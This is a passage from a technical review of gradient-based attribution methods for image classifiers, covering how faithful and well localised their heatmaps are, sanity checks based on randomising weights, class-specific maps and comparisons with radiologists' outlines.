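Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that the fine pattern reflects how the network computes its score. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values. Assuming this and an idealised model of the network, the researchers derive a link between abrupt changes in the score and high spatial frequencies in the gradient. This connects the ReLU switches, which make the gradient differ between inputs, to oscillation across pixels.

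To test the idea, they trained networks that differed only in how sharply the activation function bends. They replaced the ReLU with

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz))

This is a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as β grows (β is unrelated to the scaling factor in residual networks). The average spatial frequency of the gradient rose with β on three datasets, with ten training runs for each. Training stopped at a set accuracy for each dataset to keep the comparison fair.

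For a network trained on ten ImageNet classes, the frequency was 0.390 with the ReLU and 0.202 with a smooth activation function (β = 0.9), on an arbitrary scale. SmoothGrad lowered the frequency to 0.286 for the ReLU network but only to 0.196 for the smooth network. The smooth network's plain gradient therefore oscillated less than the ReLU network's gradient did after SmoothGrad. This is good evidence that much of the oscillation is a property of the function the network computes. It is also consistent with Woerl and colleagues' finding that a smooth activation function does not make training runs agree, since smoothing removes abrupt changes within a network, but two smooth networks can still rely on different features.

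Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues use the change in frequency to measure how unfaithful a smoothed map is. On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad scores 0.104 and the plain gradient scores zero, but the plain gradient's score is zero by definition. The measure also ignores position, so moving all the highlights off the object would not change the score. It measures how much a method changes the texture of the gradient map, not whether the map becomes a worse guide to the evidence.

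Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. For the stripe image, changing each pixel by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.06, because the sizes of the four gradients add up to 6. Adversarial training discourages such large responses to tiny changes, and a network can reduce them by relying on broader patterns instead of faint, rapidly alternating ones.

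This account fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad makes the map of a standard ResNet-50 more like the plain gradient of a robust ResNet-50. The two networks have the same layers, so pooling and striding alone probably can't explain why their gradients look different. Smilkov and colleagues found that training with random noise also made gradient maps cleaner, and that combining it with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps.

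Adversarial training changes the classifier, which may then use different evidence. A robust network's clean map therefore does not show what a standard network's noisy map should have looked like, and it cannot be used to explain the standard network's decisions.

The alternating signs therefore mostly reflect the classifier's real sensitivity to its pixels, but they are a poor guide to its evidence. Negative values in the stripe image correctly show that brightening those pixels would lower the score. They mislead only when a heatmap presents them as evidence against the class.

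A user can distinguish between kinds of sign change by recomputing the map on slightly noisy copies of the image and with a retrained network. If a pixel's sign varies between the noisy copies, it depends on hidden units that are close to switching, and no single value is very reliable. If the signs stay the same but alternate between neighbours, the network is probably comparing those pixels, and their contributions are easier to interpret as a sum than individually. If the signs change only when the network is retrained, the map may still describe this classifier correctly, but not dogs or tumours in general.

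## Why attribution maps often miss the object

Much of the attribution for a photograph may lie outside the object that the classifier names. The map may be wrong, or the classifier may be using the background, as one classifier does when it recognises boats by the surrounding water. Localisation tests alone can't distinguish a bad map from a classifier that uses unexpected evidence.

*Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) found misleading maps that did fall on the object. In a task with cats and one other class, the classifier relied mainly on the features of one class, which can be enough because their absence implies the other class. Maps for the class whose features were irrelevant still placed much of their attribution on the object, but a removal test did not confirm that those pixels mattered. The study recommends against judging maps by eye or by a single measure.

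### Pointing games, boxes and masks

The pointing game is the simplest localisation test. It counts a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies on the object. The rest of the map doesn't affect the result, so a map whose brightest pixel is on a dog scores a hit even if there is also a bright patch on the sofa.

Other tests compare the whole map with a box or an exact outline (a mask) that people have drawn around the object. Intersection over union is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover. If an object covers 30 squares of an image and the highlighted region covers 40, of which 20 are on the object, the result is 20 / (30 + 40 − 20) = 0.4. This measure needs a threshold for what counts as highlighted. Another measure, the share of all positive attribution that falls on the object, does not need a threshold.

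Murphy and Shrestha calculated this share for about 900 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines. Integrated decision gradients is a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the parts of the path where the score changes fastest.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.60 | 0.55 |
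| Integrated decision gradients | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Even the best methods put about 40% of the positive attribution outside the object. The share inside is hard to interpret without knowing the object's size, because an evenly spread map would put half its attribution inside an object that fills half the picture. It is also weak evidence of how much the highlighted pixels support the class. SmoothGrad puts a larger share inside the object than integrated gradients does, but it did much worse in the removal tests that ranked pixels by positive values.

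One way to avoid the confound is to control what the classifier can learn. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) randomly reassigned the labels of photographs, so the original content no longer predicted the class. It then added a feature, such as a watermark, to the images of one class only. A classifier that reaches more than 95% accuracy on these images must be using the watermark, so nearly all the attribution should fall on it. Researchers can then compare the map with a known correct answer, but only for a classifier trained for the test. A method that finds a watermark might still miss the subtler features that an ordinary classifier uses.

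### Grids of images

The grid pointing game works with ordinary classifiers. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced it in 2021 for networks designed to be easier to interpret. The test combines several photographs of different classes into one large image, computes a map for one of the classes, and measures how much of the positive attribution falls in that class's cell:

L = positive attribution in the right cell / positive attribution in all cells

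If the four cells of a 2 by 2 grid receive 6, 2, 1 and 1 units of positive attribution, and the first cell is the target, the map scores 0.6. An evenly spread map scores 0.25. Because the target is the whole cell, attribution on the water around a boat counts as much as attribution on the boat, so the test largely avoids the background problem.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) built such grids from photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Each cell therefore probably contains strong evidence for its own class and little for the others, but this isn't guaranteed, because the network adds up evidence from the entire grid. In one of their examples, two cells contained dogs of different breeds, and the second dog affected the logit for the first dog's class. A map for the first dog that also marked the second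 was therefore at least partly right, although the test counted this as a mistake.

Rao and colleagues' stricter test, DiFull, changes the network to pass each photograph in the grid through the convolutional layers separately and give each one its own copy of the final classification step. The logit for the top-left photograph then depends only on the top-left cell, so any attribution elsewhere must be wrong. They also put a second photograph of the top-left class in the bottom-right corner. A method that marks everything resembling the class, whether or not the network used it, will mark both photographs.

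DiFull establishes which cells cannot have influenced the output, but not which pixels within the right cell should receive attribution, so a map that marked a random corner of that cell would get a perfect score. A less artificial version, DiPart, separates only the final classification steps and allows some influence across cell borders. It gave very similar results.

### Results by method and layer

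Attribution methods differ in which part of the network they explain. Integrated gradients usually attributes the output to the pixels. Grad-CAM usually attributes it to the last convolutional layer, which is an easier task because the units there already respond to large patterns such as faces or wheels. Rao and colleagues removed this advantage by applying every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. When they applied a method at a later layer, they treated everything before it as preprocessing and enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image.

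Each test used 2,000 maps per method, computed with VGG11 and ResNet18. The table summarises the results. Occlusion is the sliding-patch method described earlier, and RISE uses random masks.

| Method | Ordinary grid, at the pixels | Ordinary grid, at the last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient and integrated gradients | Close to chance | Good, similar to Grad-CAM | Almost perfect |
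| Grad-CAM | Very poor | Good | At the last layer, worse than on the ordinary grid |
| Occlusion | Weaker than at later layers | Better | Good, with a slight drop at later layers |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The positive values of the gradient-based methods were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it when computed at the pixels, but the same methods matched Grad-CAM when computed at the last layer. Most of Grad-CAM's reputation for finding objects therefore comes from the layer where people use it rather than from its formula.

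The gradient-based methods' success on DiFull is not very impressive, because a cell that cannot affect the score has a gradient of zero and these methods therefore can't assign it any attribution. Grad-CAM lacks this guarantee and marked both photographs of the repeated class. RISE did badly because it credits a pixel in another cell whenever a random mask uncovers it along with a pixel in the right cell.

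Averages can hide the worst cases, so Rao and colleagues also sorted the maps from best to worst and averaged them in groups. Every method did badly on some grids. In many of these cases, the map marked features that fitted the class but were in another cell, and the network may have used those features.

### Smoothing and tuned relevance propagation

Attribution maps localise poorly at the pixels partly because of the alternating signs described in the previous section. The tests count only positive values, so a region whose positive and negative values cancel can score as well as one that supports the class. Suppose one of two cells contains the stripe image, with contributions of (−0.2, 1.6, −0.4, 0.8), and the other has contributions of (1.2, −1.2, 1.2, −1.2). The first cell adds 1.8 to the class score and the second adds nothing. But each has 2.4 units of positive attribution, so the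 localisation score is 0.5, the same as if the attribution were spread evenly over the two cells. Averaging the values within each cell before discarding the negative ones raises the localisation score to 1.

Rao and colleagues did something similar by blurring the signed maps with a bell-shaped filter. On VGG11, the wider the filter, the better both input times gradient and integrated gradients located the right cell. With the widest filter, 257 pixels across, integrated gradients at the pixels outperformed Grad-CAM at the last layer. However, each cell was only 224 pixels wide, so the blurred map may show which photograph the evidence came from but not which part of the photograph.

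On ResNet18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not input times gradient. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalisation, which VGG11 does not have. Batch normalisation centres the values of hidden units on zero, which makes the signs of their contributions almost arbitrary. It also moves much of the real support into the bias terms, which input times gradient leaves out. When they tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer systematically improved input times gradient.

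*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the tests to seven convolutional networks and many more layers. Integrated gradients and input times gradient improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM was poor everywhere except near the end. On VGG19, blurring the integrated gradients maps also made the method agree much more with Grad-CAM about which images were easy, raising the rank correlation between their localisation scores from 0.3 to 0.78. Since integrated gradients started from the pixels and Grad-CAM from the last layer, some of their shared failures probably come from the classifier using evidence in other cells.

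Layer-wise relevance propagation did best overall, and it located the right cell well at every depth. Its success depended on a setting called γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺)] · Rⱼ

With γ = 0, this is the epsilon rule without its ε. As γ grows, it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions. The three-pixel network from the earlier sections shows the effect:

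| γ | Map |
|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −0.8, −0.2) |
| 0.25 | (1.11, 0.04, −0.15) |
| Very large | (0.4, 0.6, 0) |

All three maps add up to the score of 1, but the negative values get closer to zero and the middle pixel changes sign. In the grid tests, maps made with γ up to 0.01 localised poorly, especially at the pixels, while maps made with larger values localised well.

Rao and colleagues explain that a large γ preserves the signs from the last layer down to the pixels. The last layer already locates the right cell well, so the pixel map does too. But the map leaves out the negative contributions in the layers between, which are part of how the network computes its output. The localisation score cannot reflect this omission because it includes only positive attribution. Rao and colleagues also show that someone could rewrite a network, without changing its outputs, so that relevance propagation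 assigns high values to pixels with no influence. A good localisation score is therefore weak evidence that these maps describe the network's calculation.

### How Grad-CAM marks regions that the network cannot see

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2017, and it became one of the most popular methods for convolutional networks. It starts with the channels of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. For each channel v, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions, which gives a single weight αᵥ. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative values to zero:

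Heatmap = ReLU(Σᵥ αᵥBᵥ)

Here Bᵥ is the array of values in channel v. In a network based on VGG16, this array has 14 by 14 positions, and software enlarges the result to 224 by 224 pixels, so each original value covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The software interpolates between the values, which makes the heatmap look smooth even though it comes from only 196 values.

Averaging the gradient discards information about position. Suppose a channel has a value of 1 in both the upper and the lower half of an image, and the score is twice the upper value. The gradient is 2 for the upper half and 0 for the lower half, so the average is 1. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by this average and marks the two halves equally, although the lower half has no effect on the score. The same averaging explains why Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class in DiFull.

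Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* (2025), prove that this can happen in a simple network before training. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max-pooling and a single linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half to zero and draw all the other weights at random from a bell curve with standard deviation τ. If the number of channels V is above 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

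[(V − 20) / √V] · √[h′w′ / (16π)] · [τ² / (hw)] · ‖m‖

The channels have h by w positions before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, and ‖m‖ measures the overall brightness of the image patch that a given position covers. The bound is the same in both halves, so Grad-CAM is expected to mark any patch that isn't black, even where the image can't affect the network's output. This happens because the channel weights αᵥ are random, so the weighted sum of the channels at an active position is as likely to be positive as negative. Grad-CAM sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is above zero.

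Results from a network with random weights are weak evidence about a trained one, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a VGG16-like network on ImageNet. They fixed at zero all the weights connecting the lowest 9 of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer to the rest of the network. This prevented the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, from affecting the output. The network was still reasonably accurate, with the right class among its top five predictions for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% without the restriction.

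They then made images with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the invisible part. Some images combined two ImageNet photographs, and others came from a generative model. They scored each heatmap by taking the square root of the sum of its squared values in the invisible part and dividing it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100. On this scale, an evenly spread map would score about 49.

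| Method | Combined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A score of 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared intensity lies in the invisible part, not that 22.7% of the attribution does. Grad-CAM therefore does much better than an even spread, but it still visibly highlights areas that cannot have influenced the decision.

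HiResCAM avoids the problem by multiplying each value by the gradient at its own position before adding up the channels. This is input times gradient applied to the last convolutional layer, a method that also did well in the grid tests. In networks such as ResNet-50, which average over all positions directly after the last convolutional layer, the gradient within a channel is the same everywhere, so switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM doesn't change the map.

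Neither method solves the problem of coarse resolution. In the restricted network, the 9 disconnected rows correspond to 144 rows of pixels when enlarged, but only 54 are invisible to the network. The other 90 can still affect the score, because units in the rows above respond to pixels well below their own position. HiResCAM leaves most of this area unmarked. A bright position in a late layer shows where a unit is, but the pixels that activated it may be some distance away.

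### Evidence shared between classes

A map can also highlight features that competing classes share. Fur, for example, may raise the logits for "dog" and "cat" by the same amount. It then belongs in the map for either logit but does not help the classifier choose between them. *CAPE* (Chowdhury, 2024) illustrates this with maps for Siberian husky and Alaskan malamute that assign similar values to the same dog. *CASE* (2025) measured how much the strongest features overlap between maps for different classes on the same image. Across five methods and four network designs, it found that most methods failed to distinguish between competing classes, even when the classes had very different meanings.

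Walter, Vreeken and Fischer argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) that explaining a single logit is a main cause of unspecific maps. The classifier chooses a class by comparing logits, and softmax depends only on the differences between them, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If that amount depends on the image, it can change every logit's map without affecting a single decision. In *Beyond Softmax* (2025), Oh and Noh describe the same weakness in Grad-CAM and related methods.

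Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, proposed a "competition for pixels". They computed input-times-gradient maps for every class of a network trained on handwritten digits. For an image of a 3, the 3 was clearly visible in every map they show, including those for 5 and 7. Many pixels had positive values in the maps for several digits.

Gupta and Arora treat a pixel's attribution as its vote for a class. Votes for different classes are comparable if each class's attributions add up to its logit, as they do for input times gradient in a ReLU network without biases. In a network with biases, they found that the sum still rose roughly in proportion to the logit. Suppose the chosen class has a logit of 10 and another class has a logit of 5. A pixel that contributes 0.2 to the first and 0.3 to the second accounts for 2% of the chosen class's logit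 but 6% of the other's, so it favours the other class.

Gupta and Arora's rule keeps a positive pixel only if its value for the chosen class is higher than for every other class, and a negative pixel only if its value is lower than for every other class. It sets all other pixels to zero. This is strict for ImageNet, where each pixel's value is compared with its values for 999 other classes. A patch of fur would disappear from the map for "dog" if it supported one other animal slightly more. Gupta and Arora argue that enough evidence remains in a trained network because the chosen logit is often two to four times as large as the others.

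Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, an earlier version of their paper, use a softer competition. They first compute a map H for each class in a chosen set K. At each pixel, they then apply softmax across the maps:

M_c = exp(H_c / t) / Σₖ exp(Hₖ / t), with t = 0.1

M_c is class c's share of the pixel. The final map is H_c · M_c where M_c exceeds an equal share, 1 / |K|, by more than 0.01, and zero elsewhere. Because t is small, a class whose attribution is modestly higher than the others' gets most of the pixel.

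An example with three classes shows what the procedure keeps:

| Pixel | Dog map | Cat map | Volcano map | Dog's share | Final value for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Fur | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Edge in the background | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0 |

The edge disappears because it supports all three classes equally. The fur remains at half strength because it separates the two animals from the volcano. Keeping the fur is an advantage over methods that subtract one class's map from another's, which would remove it completely. *CASE*, for instance, subtracts the parts of the gradient that a class shares with the classes most often confused with it.

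The result depends on the set of classes. If K contains only "dog" and "cat", an equal share is 0.5 and the fur disappears here too. Walter and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the set: the classes that matter for the task, the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or only the most and least probable. The choice determines whether the map shows, for example, evidence for "dog" over "cat" or for "dog" over "volcano". As with a baseline, readers need to know the choice to interpret the map. Even when the fur disappears from the map, it is still evidence for "dog" in the sense that its presence raises the "dog" logit.

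Walter and colleagues tested the method on 12,500 grids, each made of four ImageNet photographs, and on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. The table shows the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct region for ResNet50, before and after the competition. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that also blocks negative values during the backward pass.

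| Method | Grids | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.15 → 0.18 |

The gains on the grids are large, but the test suits the method unusually well. The set K consisted of the four classes in the grid, so the choice at each pixel was between the same classes whose cells the test compares. Someone with an ordinary photograph doesn't have a list of the classes in it. Gains were less even on the vision transformer, where Grad-CAM rose only from 0.40 to 0.43, while integrated gradients rose from 0.36 to 0.50.

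The small gains on COCO are closer to what a user might expect, though that test was hard for a different reason. It included every labelled object that covered at least 1% of the image and whose class had a probability of at least 0.0001. That is a tenth of what each class would get if the classifier divided its probability equally among 1,000 classes. The test therefore included objects that the classifier had hardly recognised, for which a map has little evidence to find.

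The final version, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 18 attribution methods and 7 network designs. Walter and colleagues report improvements of up to a factor of two on common benchmarks, including the grid pointing game. The evidence supports their claim that shared evidence makes maps unspecific, at least when an image contains several recognisable objects. It is less clear that the competition explains a single decision better. In the earlier version, a test restored the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image. Grad-CAM scored 0.73 without the competition and 0.74 with it on ResNet50, and 0.54 without it and 0.51 with it on the transformer. Walter and colleagues attribute such results to the test favouring whole objects, whereas their maps may mark only a distinctive part, such as the handle of a mug.

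### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

The location of a finding matters in medicine, and a heatmap over the wrong part of a lung could mislead a doctor. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, on several network designs and ten conditions commonly diagnosed on chest X-rays, such as lung lesions and fluid around the lungs. One measure was the overlap between the heatmap and an expert's outline of the abnormality. The other, like the pointing game, did not require the heatmap to find the abnormality's full extent.

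Saporta and colleagues also measured a radiologist's performance on the same task. This comparison is the main strength of the design, because experts draw different outlines, so even a good map would not overlap perfectly. Grad-CAM generally located the abnormalities best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologist. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologist was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, as expected from a map with so few positions.

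Comparing a heatmap with a radiologist's outline cannot determine whether the heatmap or the classifier was at fault. A network may recognise a condition from a medical device or from the condition's effects elsewhere in the chest, and an accurate map would then miss the outline. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* also found that Grad-CAM localised better when the classifier was more confident, which suggests that some of the poor maps reflect weak or unusual evidence in the classifier. In either case, a doctor cannot rely on the heatmap to find the abnormality.

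Some newer studies report much better agreement. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with radiologists' outlines on 912 lung scans. The average intersection over union was 0.72, and the brightest point fell on the lesion in 91% of cases (the pointing game). The study reports only three to five cases in which the heatmap missed or under-highlighted a lesion, typically because the lesion was faint or smaller than 3 millimetres. But a 91% hit rate means the brightest point was outside the outline in about 80 scans, so the radiologists reviewing the heatmaps apparently used a much looser standard than the pointing game.

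With the heatmaps, the three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they always read the scans without heatmaps first, so part of the improvement may come from seeing the same scans again. The developers were also testing their own classifier on one type of disease, so the result does not show that Grad-CAM is reliable for chest images in general.

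In *PulmoX-Net* (2026), a study of a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians rated 100 Grad-CAM heatmaps. In 95% of them, the highlighted area at least partly matched the expected region of the abnormality, but 9% highlighted visible artefacts. *PulmoX-Net* recommends using the heatmaps only as a rough guide to location. The network had classified all 100 images correctly, so the ratings don't show how often heatmaps look equally plausible when the diagnosis is wrong.

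## Whether the map depends on the classifier that was trained

A heatmap can highlight the object even if it depends little on what the classifier learned. An edge detector also outlines objects, without using the classifier at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers and checking whether its attribution maps changed.

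### The randomisation tests

Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

A variant of the randomisation test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others with their trained weights. If randomisation changes the network's outputs but not the map, the map cannot explain those outputs.

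In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

In their main experiments, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared the maps by the rank correlation of their pixels, with and without signs, and by two measures of visual similarity. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and the other measure compares the directions of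 edges. Comparing a gradient map with a map of random numbers gave scores within 0.002 of zero on all four measures.

| Method | Weights randomised from the top | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Absolute values stay similar, signed correlation drops to about zero | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
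| Guided backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the weight test.

For input times gradient and integrated gradients, the verdict depends on the sign. With absolute values, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several stages of randomisation. With signs, the correlation disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were random. A row of five pixels from a white digit on black shows why:

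| | Pixel values | Gradient | Input times gradient | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0) | (0.3, −1, 2, −1, 0.5) | (0, 0, 2, −0.9, 0) | (0, 0, 2, 0.9, 0) |
| Random network | (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0) | (−2, 0.4, −1.5, 1.2, −0.7) | (0, 0, −1.5, 1.08, 0) | (0, 0, 1.5, 1.08, 0) |

The gradients have nothing in common, but both absolute maps show the same two pixels, because multiplying by zero removes the black background. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, likewise found that multiplying by the input carries its structure into the map whatever the network's weights are. They also found that conclusions about images do not directly apply to text.

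These two methods therefore depend on the trained weights, but a heatmap of absolute values hides most of the effect of randomising them. Class competition makes the effect visible. Gupta and Arora found that their competitive maps became almost blank when they randomised any layer of VGG-19.

The result also depends on the measure used. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of guided backpropagation.

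Some of the resemblance to an edge detector comes from the network's design. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3-by-3 filter across a grey image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it are active. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern of active positions differs, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

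### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation blocks negative gradients at each ReLU, as well as gradients at inactive units. Its maps look much cleaner than plain gradient maps, which made the method popular. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that the maps look clean because they are partial copies of the image.

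Suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0) and activates four hidden units. Two of them have the filter (1, 1) and two have the filter (1, −1), so each unit has the value 1. In each pair, the units have weights of 2 and −1 for the "dog" logit and weights of −2 and 1 for the "cat" logit.

| Class | Logit | Gradient | Guided backpropagation | Guided map after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
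| Dog | 2 | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cat | −2 | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

The gradients have opposite signs, as they should, but the guided maps are the same after rescaling, and both are copies of the patch. A filter is active when it resembles the patch at least slightly, so the sum of the active filters points roughly in the patch's direction. The true gradient adds some of these filters and subtracts others, depending on the class, but guided backpropagation drops the subtractions.

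Nie and colleagues prove that this happens in a network with one convolutional layer, random weights and many filters. The guided map approximates the image for every class, while the gradient approximates random noise. Small filters make the image easier to recover because a small patch has few values. Nie and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 filters of 3 by 3 colour pixels are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected network, where each unit takes the whole image as input, gave a worse copy with 70,000 hidden units than a convolutional network did with 64 filters.

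Training makes the copy selective because the first filters of a trained network mostly detect edges. Flat areas activate few units and drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background, leaving what looks like a careful drawing of the object. When Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained weights up to its last block of convolutional layers and left the later weights random, the drawing looked almost the same as in the fully trained network. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the guided map.

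Guided backpropagation depends on the early layers but very little on the layers that choose the class. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that its maps did not change at all, however many layers they randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced part of that result to a bug in the code that kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. After they fixed the bug, randomising the later layers still changed the maps very little.

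### How non-negative backward rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. Their explanation applies to rules that split relevance into non-negative shares, such as the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

Suppose every layer has two units. The first upper unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower unit and 30% to the second. The second upper unit passes on 40% and 60%. Written as a matrix, with one column for each upper unit and a semicolon between rows, this is

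A = [0.7 0.4; 0.3 0.6]

Two such layers multiply to A² = [0.61 0.52; 0.39 0.48]. If "dog" puts all its relevance on the first unit at the top and "cat" puts all of it on the second, the columns of the product are the maps for the two classes:

| Layers | Map for "dog" | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
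| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the two maps are practically identical. Every layer mixes the old columns using non-negative weights, so the new columns lie between the old ones and the gap shrinks. The product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. The result then points in the same direction regardless of what relevance enters at the top, and the later layers can change only its size and sign. Rescaling the heatmap removes the difference in size, leaving only the sign.

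Negative shares can prevent this. If one upper unit passes on shares of 2 and −1 and the other passes on shares of 3 and −2, the matrix is [2 3; −1 −2]. Each column still adds up to 1, but two such layers multiply to [1 0; 0 1], which restores the original difference between "dog" and "cat".

Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of infinitely many non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. Because real networks have a limited number of layers, the researchers also measured how far the convergence goes in practice. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two unrelated random vectors, propagated both back towards the pixels, and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network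 on 200 images.

| Backward rule | Does its direction stop depending on later layers? |
|---|---|
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 | Yes, as the theorem predicts |
| Alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 | Yes in the tests, despite its negative shares |
| PatternAttribution | Yes in the tests, but more slowly |
| Guided backpropagation, Deconvolution, RectGrad | Yes in the tests, though the theorem does not cover them |
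| Epsilon rule with ε = 0 | No, because it equals input times gradient in these networks |
| DeepLIFT | No, because positive and negative relevance affect each other |

RectGrad is a relative of guided backpropagation that blocks all but the largest contributions. Almost every rule marked "yes" reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Even in the six-layer network, the median for the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 was above 0.999999. When Sixt and colleagues changed DeepLIFT to keep positive and negative relevance apart, it converged too, which is good evidence for their explanation. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM avoid this convergence because they use the ordinary gradient. Methods that work only by covering parts of the image avoid it because they have no backward pass.

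PatternAttribution shows why an attribution method should not be judged by a single test. It was the method that resisted the added checkerboard in Kindermans and colleagues' experiments, but randomising VGG-16's last layer did little more than reverse the sign of PatternAttribution's map.

Maps can fail to distinguish between classes even when the network's trained weights are left intact. For one picture shown to VGG-16, the alpha-beta maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable after rescaling. Across the 200 images, the SSIM between maps for the correct class and a random class was very close to 1 for the converging rules and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

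A common remedy uses the epsilon rule in the final fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. With this remedy, VGG-16's maps respond to the later layers, but mainly by getting brighter in some areas and darker in others, while the fine detail stays the same. This may explain how relevance propagation can locate the right photograph in a grid without showing which details inside it support the class. In ResNet-50, the remedy did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

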